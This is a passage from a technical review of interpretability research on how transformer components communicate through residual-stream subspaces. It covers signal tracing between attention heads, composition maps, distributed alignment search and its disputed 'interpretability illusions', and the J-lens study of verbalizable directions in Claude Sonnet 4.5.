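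The method treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as the signal. If five slices contribute 10, 6, 1, −2 and −3, the first two are the signal and the last three are noise. This rule tends to make signals look small, because negative terms cancel some of the positive ones. Even allowing for that, the signals were strikingly small. When a head put most of its attention on one token, it usually used no more than 20 of its 64 slices, and often only two or three. Head 4.11 mainly used one, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens.

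Most earlier heads write at least a little into the directions that any later head reads, so tracing every contribution in GPT-2 small gives an unreadable result. Keeping only the signal made the known connections much easier to see. Franco and Crovella traced the indirect-object circuit on 256 prompts, and their result broadly matched the hand-traced version. Of the heads in the most frequent connections, 52 percent belonged to the known circuit, and they made up 69 percent of that circuit's heads.

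They also compared removing a signal only from the input of the head being studied with removing it from the writer's output, where any later component can read it. Almost all the removals they tested made the model worse at the task, even though a removal at one head's input barely changed the stream (the cosine similarity before and after was generally above 0.999). In some cases, removing the signal from the writer's output did less damage than removing it at the head's input, presumably because later components compensated. In others it did more, presumably because other heads read the signal too, so a low-dimensional channel between two components can still be read by others.

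Franco and Crovella suggest that individual slices match a model's features so well because of what attention has to do. If a head must give a high score when one token has feature x and the other has feature y, the most effective slice of a given strength reads exactly along those two features' directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that this sparse pattern develops during training in a toy model.

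A later paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), looks for the signals that cause a head to attend to a token, and reports "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refines the method by treating each combination of an earlier component and a slice as a possible signal, then removing the most important signals until the head no longer attends to the token. Most of the resulting signals use a single slice. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154.

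A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from the text where it was strongest, and a second test checked whether a judge could use the description to tell such text from random text. By this standard, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The standard is fairly lenient because it was designed to separate signals from noise and doesn't measure how complete a description is.

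The signals also varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, swapping the order of the names systematically changed the signals that the same heads received. In Pythia-160M, small changes of wording mattered more. When Franco and colleagues ran the task in several languages, the model often reused the same heads but sent them language-specific signals. A researcher therefore can't describe a head's interface from a handful of English prompts, though these results don't mean that any one signal changes its meaning. The method also explains only where a head attends, not what content it then moves.

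### A map of every pair

Wang calculated the composition score, which he calls the coupling coefficient, for every pair of writer and reader in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The writers and readers are heads, neurons, the embedding and the final matrix. GPT-2 small alone has 633 million pairs.

Averaged over the three types of composition, 70 to 89 percent of each model's head pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance. Some pairs scored above chance and others scored below it, which Wang calls avoidance. In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs were above chance for key composition and 34 percent were below. For value composition, 25 percent were above and 65 percent were below, so in most pairs, part of what the earlier head writes lies outside the directions that the later head reads for its values.

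Avoidance would be valuable if it kept heads apart, but it is measured in standard deviations below chance, and the actual reduction in overlap can be small. For one pair in GPT-2 small, complete separation would be 36 standard deviations below chance. The median for avoidant value pairs is 10, and at that level a pair like this one would still have about 72 percent of the mean squared overlap of random directions. Overlap above chance also doesn't by itself show a channel, since any tendency of heads to use the same parts of the stream would push many pairs above chance without creating a channel between any two of them.

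Wang therefore selected connections with a stricter test, which compared each pair of heads with others of the same connection type and the same distance in layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads (3.7 percent) passed. These were often long-range, with a median distance of five layers. Head 4.11 was the top-ranked key-composition writer for every induction head, even though Merullo and colleagues found no dominant slice in that connection. Both results make sense if the connection is strong but uses many directions.

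Among neurons, by contrast, most pairs are aligned about as much as expected by chance, but a few are far more aligned. Wang found 2,066 pairs in GPT-2 small with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, when the number expected by chance is practically zero. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so the connections show up in the model's activity as well as in its weights.

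### Whether training opens channels or closes them

Before training, only 2 to 3 percent of head pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many were that far below. Strong coupling developed first, and after 1,000 training steps 61 percent of Pythia-160M's key-composition pairs were above chance and almost none were below. Coupling weaker than chance developed mainly after that, and by the end of training it was present in 27 percent of key-composition pairs and 63 percent of value-composition pairs. The order was the same in Pythia-2.8B.

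These results bear on an earlier dispute on LessWrong. In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, johnswentworth (2023) distinguishes systems in which modules are scarce from systems in which channels are scarce. Modules are scarce when twelve people share a tiny house, because they can hardly avoid learning what everyone else is doing and isolation takes effort. Fur trappers scattered across Montana have scarce channels, since they are isolated by default and communicating takes effort. johnswentworth hypothesizes that a neural network starts out like the trappers, discarding nearly all information, so training would have to build every channel and would tend to make each one as small as possible.

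In the comments, MadHatter argues that attention is nearly uniform before training, so each head passes on an average of all earlier positions, and any change causes small changes almost everywhere downstream. On this view, the idea of scarce channels describes a trained transformer better than an untrained one. Erik Jenner adds that a random network can preserve all of its input, because a random square matrix is almost always invertible, so the issue may be whether the information is in a usable form. johnswentworth thinks this is probably right. MadHatter's measurement was inconclusive. Many directions in the first residual stream vector had almost no effect on the last one, but many others had effects close to the largest.

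Wang's results favor MadHatter's description of the weights. An untrained transformer has weak connections between all its heads, and training strengthens some and later weakens others. But the map can't show how much usable information these connections carry, so it doesn't refute the version of the hypothesis that survives Jenner's objection. Bushnaq, who later co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition*, points out that if networks did pass on little information by default, unintended channels should be rare too.

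### Testing a community of heads

Wang then grouped GPT-2 small's heads into five communities with more connections inside them than between them. The separation is modest, as the share of connections within communities is only 28 percentage points higher than random wiring would produce. One community of 30 heads contains all five main induction heads and two of the three main mover heads from the indirect-object circuit.

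To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's average loss was about 12.6 nats on the first block and 0.2 on the second, and this difference measures its ability to copy from the context. Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7 percent of the difference. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 percent.

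The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8 percent, and the other 25 heads alone accounted for 72.9 percent. These shares add up to more than the total, so the two groups' effects overlap or depend on one another. This makes the community a better unit of study than the five heads. But the community isn't specific to copying, since the ablation also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats.

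The result held up well in GPT-2 medium, where a community of 47 heads accounted for 93.4 percent of copying, compared with 2.0 percent for random sets. It was less informative in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Ablating the community in GPT-2 large raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In GPT-Neo, ablating even random sets of heads removed most of the copying.

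### Deleting two shared dimensions

If the copying circuit had a private channel, deleting that channel should stop the copying and leave other abilities mostly intact. Wang came close to testing this. He found the ten directions that heads and the input and output matrices use most, then chose the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. He removed both from the stream before every layer and before the final matrix.

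| Model | Copying removed | Increase in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Copying removed by deleting two random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.2% |

Copying clearly depends on these two dimensions, but so does much else. Even the smallest increase in loss, 1.3 nats, cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a quarter of its previous value, on (geometric) average. Random guessing among roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so an increase of 9.7 leaves Pythia-2.8B about as bad as guessing or worse, and damage that large would almost certainly disrupt copying too. Such broad damage is unsurprising because the selection method starts with the directions that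 the most components share.

The deletion was more selective in GPT-2 small, where loss rose only from 12.56 to 12.84 nats on the first random block but from 0.25 to 11.89 on the repeated block. Deleting the two directions along which activations varied most removed 87.4 percent of copying but raised the loss on ordinary text by 7.0 nats. Wang's directions are therefore more specific to copying than those two, but they are still far from a private interface.

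The increase in loss is an imperfect measure of how many other functions use these two dimensions, because some of the damage may have other causes. Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages but set the two dimensions to zero, which can do extra damage. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the deleted plane also lies close to the coordinates with the largest activations (cosine 0.84), so removing it could disturb normalization.

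Wang also tried deleting three or four directions in the Pythia models. This made little difference to copying in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, but in Pythia-2.8B the share of copying removed rose from 85.9 to 97.7 percent with three and 100.1 percent with four. The loss on ordinary text increased each time, reaching 10.6 to 12.4 nats above normal with four. Wang concludes that two dimensions are the minimal effective choice, but the check didn't include deleting just one, so it can't show that two are necessary.

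### Why linear readers need fixed directions

A channel is useful as an interface only if its signal has a fixed meaning. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture guarantees a fixed meaning for some features. Its theorem assumes that components add to the stream, that the same weights apply at every position, and that attention heads' value and output matrices and the model's final matrix read the stream linearly. The theorem applies to any feature that occurs in more than one context and whose value the same linear reader can recover in all of them.

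Such a reader computes w · h, where h is the stream's value and w is a fixed vector. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, then

w · h₁ = w · h₂, so w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

The two stream values can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to w, and all the information the reader receives about the feature lies along w. For example, the information that a text is about France must lie in the same subspace whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille.

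The proof is correct, but it assumes that one linear reader works in every context, which is much of what one would want to know. Because of interference, this can only be approximately true. The theorem also doesn't restrict which other components may write along w. So it supports a fixed meaning for the value a particular reader receives, but it doesn't show that access is limited or that other writes leave the value unchanged.

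The theorem doesn't apply to nonlinear readers. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its final matrix. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe trained on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern and the linear probe succeeded too. An MLP reader therefore works with linear structure but doesn't require it. This matters in ordinary transformers because their MLP layers also read the residual stream, and the neurons in those layers can jointly extract information that no single direction contains.

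The researchers also tested whether language models have the structure the theorem describes. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the representation of a word such as "France" with the representations of phrases that refer to the same thing indirectly. On four datasets, the word's representation was more similar to those of phrases for the same concept than to those of phrases for other concepts in 86 to 98 percent of attention heads. This fits the idea of a shared direction, but greater similarity is a much weaker condition than lying in exactly the same subspace.

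### Separate subspaces with shared heads

A transformer can separate information perfectly without using separate components to process it. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The models represent these factors in perpendicular subspaces, and the correct way to update each one is known, so one might expect each factor to have its own head or group of heads.

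The task doesn't require a separate head for each factor, because it fixes only the sum of what all the heads write into each subspace. If a factor needs an update of 0.6, one head can write all of it, or two heads can write 0.3 each while also updating a second factor. In the experiments, some heads specialized in one factor, some combined to update one, and others contributed to several. The outcome depended on the statistics of the data, the number of heads and the course of training. A head's attention pattern could look meaningless even though the heads together performed exactly the right computation. The paper proposes a measure that combines attention weights with what each head writes, so that researchers can add up the contributions to one subspace across heads.

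Similar sharing seems to occur in language models. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task, and a head's role depended on which others were active. Anyone replacing one of these heads would have to consider every subspace it writes to and every other head that contributes to the same task. The subspace may therefore be a better place to look for an interface than the boundary of a head.

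## Finding subspaces that act as variables, and testing them

With composition scores and signal tracing, researchers start from heads and look for what passes between them. They can also start with a variable they think the model computes and search for a subspace that holds it. If the search succeeds, they can change the variable's value directly by editing that subspace. But a flexible search can also find subspaces that pass this test even though the model never uses them.

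### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which many later studies build on. It tests whether a network follows a simple algorithm that a researcher has proposed:

1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task, and pick one of its variables.
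2. Choose a place in the network, such as the stream after a certain layer, and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
3. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source. The result is the target output.
4. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate both activations with an orthogonal matrix R, copy k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
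5. Adjust R by gradient descent, over many pairs of inputs, until the network's output matches the target. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, and m is a vector with ones at the k chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere, step 4 replaces h_b with

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ R h_b + m ⊙ R h_s]

This is ordinary subspace patching, except that the subspace is learned. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, called swap accuracy here, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

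Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the proposed variable is x₁, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). With x₁ changed to 1, the algorithm gives "true". Copying only h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false" and the prediction fails. But the weights simply rotate the input by 20 degrees. Rotating back gives two coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂, and copying the first one produces the neuron values (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, so the network answers "true". The variable exists, but it is a direction and not a neuron.

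In a larger test, a network received two pairs of objects and had to answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS searched for one variable per pair, recording whether its objects matched. On the inputs used for the search, swap accuracy reached 100 percent when each variable had eight of the first layer's 16 dimensions, compared with at most 73 percent when each variable had to correspond to a group of whole neurons.

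The second test used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace that seemed to record whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and swapping it was also 100 percent accurate. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside this subspace and found that it divides almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying each word, so the model was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the matching objects stayed at chance, so the network in that test had computed the relation. A perfect swap score therefore doesn't show that a subspace holds only the proposed variable.

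### Price comparisons in Alpaca

DAS needs a separate search for every possible number of dimensions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed the need for these searches with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions together with the rotation. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, which was large for such methods at the time. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds.

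Two of the four algorithms tested reached swap accuracies slightly above Alpaca's own accuracy of 85 percent on the task. One checks whether the price is above the lower bound (90 percent), and the other checks it against both bounds separately (86 percent). The remaining two, one based on the midpoint of the bounds and one that stores the whole interval, reached 70 and 72 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a random rotation. In the successful searches, each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

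The subspaces also worked in new settings. A rotation trained on one pair of bounds had a swap accuracy of 95 percent on another pair. Accuracy was 83 percent when irrelevant text came before the instruction, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". So the subspace seems to carry the result of a comparison rather than the word Alpaca is about to produce.

These transfer tests matter more than the initial score. On an untrained model of the same design, Boundless DAS initially scored up to 69 percent, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but its score fell to zero on the transfer tests.

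### Dividing the whole space without a hypothesis

DAS can only find variables that someone has thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the entire residual stream into perpendicular subspaces using only the model's activations.

Huang and Hahn start from the idea that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "of", so the features for the previous token can act as values of one variable. Since overlap between such features causes little interference, a model might give each group its own subspace, with superposition inside the subspaces but not between them. They trained a toy network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, and it arranged them this way.

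To find the subspaces, they use distances between activations. Suppose one group has three features in the horizontal plane of a three-dimensional space, another group has two features along the vertical axis, and every activation combines one feature from each. Seen from above, all the activations lie on three lines, so each has close neighbors. A plane that mixes the two groups would spread them out. The method therefore looks for the rotation R that minimizes

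(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾, ĥ_n*⁽ˢ⁾)

where N is the number of activations, ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated activation R h_n in subspace s, and n* is its nearest neighbor there. The search begins with small subspaces of equal size. It merges two of them whenever their mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other, stays above a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on five pieces of information from known circuits in GPT-2 small, such as the previous token at layer 4. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, patched each subspace in turn, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from groups of sparse autoencoder features and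 0.21 for a random division. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. They chose the method's settings by their results on these same tests, so 0.71 is probably a little too high. For the name of the repeated person at layer 8, the coefficient was only 0.50 before adjusting for the subspaces' size, and the autoencoder groups reached 0.74.

The subspaces usually had consistent meanings. At layer 4, one held the current token, and others held the previous token, the position and the topic. But a subspace's meaning could change when the text contained a certain pattern or triggered a certain mechanism.

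The largest models Huang and Hahn tried were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. One prompt includes the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must later name the field. It can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". On prompts like this, Qwen copied about 60 percent of the time. When Huang and Hahn patched in a 256-dimensional subspace from prompts about made-up people, about whom the model had no stored facts, Qwen copied every time. Patching the same subspace from prompts that disrupted only the copying left the share of recalled answers unchanged. A separate 64-dimensional subspace mattered only for copying. The separation is unusually clean, though nobody knows the full circuits in these models.

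Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for some of the small subspaces. They also acknowledge that the method assumes strong orthogonality between meaningful subspaces. That assumption is hard to meet in a crowded stream. The smallest subspaces they start from have 32 dimensions, so at most 24 orthogonal ones fit in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. If a layer uses more variables than that, some must share a subspace.

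### Task subspaces in 2026

More recent studies look for the subspace that records which task a model is doing when it has to infer the task from examples in the prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) find that about 70 of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions, less than 2 percent, carry most of the causal effect of this information.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) locates a subspace of this kind in the same model. It patches the residual stream from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one, layer by layer, to see where the task information becomes available. The information becomes available only deep in the network, and the paper extracts its subspace at layer 30. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so few components remain to read the subspace, and it may partly encode the answer rather than the task.

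The subspace that holds task information may also differ between contexts. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) patches concept subspaces in the much larger Llama-3.1 70B, and applies an orthogonal transformation before transferring a structure from one context to another. If the transformation is necessary, a component with fixed read directions could not use the subspace in the same way in both contexts.

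### How a swap can succeed in the wrong place

DAS evaluates a subspace only by the network's output, so a swap can succeed in a subspace that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion.

Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component reads this coordinate. Later components do read the second coordinate, but it is always 0. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, so neither one carries the feature to the output. Now swap along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, with base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0). Their projections onto v differ by √2, so the new activation is

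h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The difference came from the disconnected coordinate, and the swap moved part of it into the dormant coordinate. Later components now receive a 1 in the dormant coordinate, which never happens in normal use, and the output may change just as if the feature had appeared. Swapping either coordinate alone would not change the output.

This can happen even when the real signal takes another path. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x, so the signal passes through h₃. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. This is the correct output for a swap, though h₃ still has its old value.

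Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The layer 8 MLP lies between the heads that write the position of the repeated name and those that read it, but contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. Using DAS, the researchers found a direction in these activations. Swapping activations along it removed 46.7 percent of the difference between the two names' logits. Without its disconnected part, the direction removed only 13.5 percent. Swapping all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the original answer. The researchers also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned.

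They expect most MLP layers between two communicating components to contain such directions, because the signal in the stream affects these layers' activations whether or not the layers use it. This may also explain why ROME, a knowledge-editing method, can change a fact by editing layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits closely resemble swaps that depend on a disconnected part.

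A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 did much better. Swapping it removed 140.7 percent of the difference and changed the answer in 74.8 percent of cases. Removing the part that the three main mover heads can't read reduced the first figure only to 127.5 percent. The inhibition heads write to this direction, as the known circuit predicts. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the stream, because everything computed so far at a token position has to pass through it. Swapping the trained direction changed more answers than swapping the whole stream, which changed 54.8 percent, so the search may have exaggerated the natural effect somewhat.

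### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS and reject the word "illusion". They argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject good directions. In the three-number network, swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. If one first removes the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the swap changes the output only to 1.8, so the check makes an obviously correct direction look like an illusion.

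That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Subspace patching normally uses vectors of length one, and rescaling the vector brings the output back to 5. But rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, because the network has a single output and reads only one direction. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check is reliable. Still, activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a direction that matches a real variable may include some of this variation.

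Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from language models. Swapping the MLP direction changed GPT-2 small's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the difference in logits but changes nothing in practice. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial effects matter, since several components often contribute to one signal and three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues add that, in the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so DAS may find only a way to produce one particular answer.

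The two groups largely agree about where the signal is. In their own search, Wu and colleagues reached a swap accuracy of about 70 percent in the stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. Each head in that layer gave 0 percent on its own, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20 percent. The signal is therefore easier to find in the shared stream than in any one head.

Makelov and colleagues show that a successful swap doesn't prove that the model uses a subspace. The reply shows that a disconnected part doesn't rule out such use, and that a direction should first work reliably on examples outside its training data. The disconnected part still matters for an interface, whatever it is called, because other components can't use a value they can't read.

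### Maps that do the computing themselves

DAS allows only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map can replace R, then under fairly mild assumptions one can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it.

Two of the assumptions explain why. First, different inputs always produce different activations, so an activation contains enough information to identify the input. A flexible map can therefore do its own calculation of the algorithm's variable and store the result in a separate coordinate. Second, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. After a swap, the inverse map can produce whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer, so the perfect match results from the map's own computation.

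This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map to match Pythia models to an algorithm for the indirect-object task. With an eight-layer map, swap accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model was nearly perfect before and throughout training, although the model only starts to learn the task around step 3,000. They also matched the algorithm to two smaller models that never learn the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the larger model was fully trained, so their success tracked what the model had learned.

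Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. For interfaces, a partial answer is that the map should compute no more than the components that read the value can. A single neuron or head applies fixed matrices to the normalized stream, so a rotation is a reasonable match. But a search limited to rotations may miss a variable that only a whole MLP layer can extract.

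### Four tests for an interface

Together, these disputes suggest four tests that a subspace should pass before anyone treats it as an interface:

1. The swap works. The output should change as the variable predicts, and much more reliably than with a random rotation or an untrained network.
2. Unrelated behavior stays unchanged. The subspace that held two words instead of a relation could fail here, since a swap would also disturb any component that uses the words. The two dimensions that Wang deleted to stop copying clearly fail, because the deletion also did great damage on ordinary text.
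3. No other route carries the value. A second search in the remaining dimensions, and at other token positions, should find nothing that also passes the swap test. In the three-number network, h₃ is at right angles to the illusory direction and passes as well, which exposes the problem.
4. The result holds on new inputs, including new wording and new answer formats.

The table applies the tests to the main published cases. A dash means that the main experiments did not address the test.

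| Candidate | Swap works | Unrelated behavior unchanged | No other route | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching objects, small network (Geiger and colleagues) | Yes, 100% | Only for the other pair | Yes, within the layer | — |
| Price comparisons, Alpaca (Wu and colleagues, 2023) | Yes, 86–90% | — | — | Yes |
| Name position, GPT-2 small's stream (Makelov and colleagues) | Mostly, about 75% | — | Mostly | Yes |
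| Name position, GPT-2 small's MLP (Makelov and colleagues) | Rarely, 4% | — | No | Weakly |
| Remembered facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Huang and Hahn) | Only for disabling recall | Only for copying | Doubtful | Yes |

The name-position direction in GPT-2 small's stream comes closest to acting as a variable. It works with new names and sentence templates, and when Wu and colleagues searched all the earlier token positions together for the same information, swap accuracy was only 3 percent. A search of the stream's remaining dimensions would still be useful. In Qwen, a second subspace also seems to hold remembered facts. That experiment used made-up people, so it shows that patching can disable a memory, but it doesn't show that patching can replace one fact with another.

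No case passes all four tests, and the second has received the least attention. A model that does only one task has little unrelated behavior to disturb, and the studies of language models mostly measured the answer to a single kind of question. A better test would swap the subspace's values between passages of ordinary text that don't involve the variable, then compare the change in the model's predictions with the change caused by equally large edits to a random subspace. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) uses a similar control for a different purpose. It makes equally large changes to the three components most closely tied to a task and the three least tied to it, to check that the effect depends on the direction of a change and not just its size.

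## A common format that many circuits read

The studies in the previous section each looked for a particular variable, usually on one task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked instead for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word later, whatever the text is about. The model also uses many of these directions when it reasons silently, and its weights connect to them more broadly than to other directions. These directions are the strongest candidate so far for an interface that emerged in training. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

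### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a simple way to look at the stream partway through a model. It applies the final normalization and the final matrix W_U to the stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ, as if no layers remained:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top few tokens roughly describe what the stream holds. The method works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers the top tokens are often meaningless, because the model may represent a concept there along a different direction from the one the final matrix reads.

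The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it shows how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final stream at that position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

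Suppose a model has a two-dimensional stream. Its middle layers store "France" in the first coordinate, but the final matrix reads "France" from the second. On half of all passages, later layers add twice the first coordinate to the second, and on the other half they do nothing. If the stream is (1, 0), the logit lens gives "France" a score of 0 before normalization. Averaged over all passages, the later layers add the first coordinate to the second once, so J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and the J-lens gives a score of 1.

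The averaging matters because the derivative on a single passage would also reflect what the model was doing with the concept in that passage. On prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens found the step more reliably than the logit lens, even when the researchers averaged over only 10 passages.

### The J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token, called the token's J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors overlap, and in the middle layers they span most of the stream. A combination of all of them could describe almost any activation, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative coefficients.

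This makes the J-space different from a subspace. For example, suppose a plane contains three J-lens vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart, and only one can be used at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the center. If an activation of length one is 30 degrees from the first ray, on the side of the second, its J-space part is the nearest point on the first ray. That part has length 0.87, and the remainder has length 0.5. But the remainder has a dot product of 0.43 with the second J-lens vector. The J-space and the remainder share the same two dimensions, and no single projection matrix can separate them for every activation.

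In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings become meaningful about 38 percent of the way through the layers. After about 92 percent, they mostly show the token the model is about to produce. In between, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a time, and together they account for less than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

The number of separate ideas is probably smaller than 25, because several tokens may describe facets of the same object or scene. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of information sharing in the brain that inspired the paper, suggest this in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and later experiments supported them. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals,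 nearly all of them appeared after it had read the first few, because the vectors were jointly representing the category rather than storing the list.

### Swapping one concept for another

To replace a concept, Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens vectors of the old and new tokens in a two-column matrix V. They calculate the activation's coordinates along the two vectors, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchange the two coordinates:

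h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. The vectors come from ordinary text and aren't fitted to the task, which avoids much of the risk that a flexible search finds a subspace that works only on its training examples.

In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, including the one just before the answer, made the model say "Rugby". Across 14 categories, a swap put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials, even though the researchers chose only items that had ranked outside the top ten.

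This isn't very surprising, since the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. So the researchers also built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging activations on prompts like "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, its effect fell to zero.

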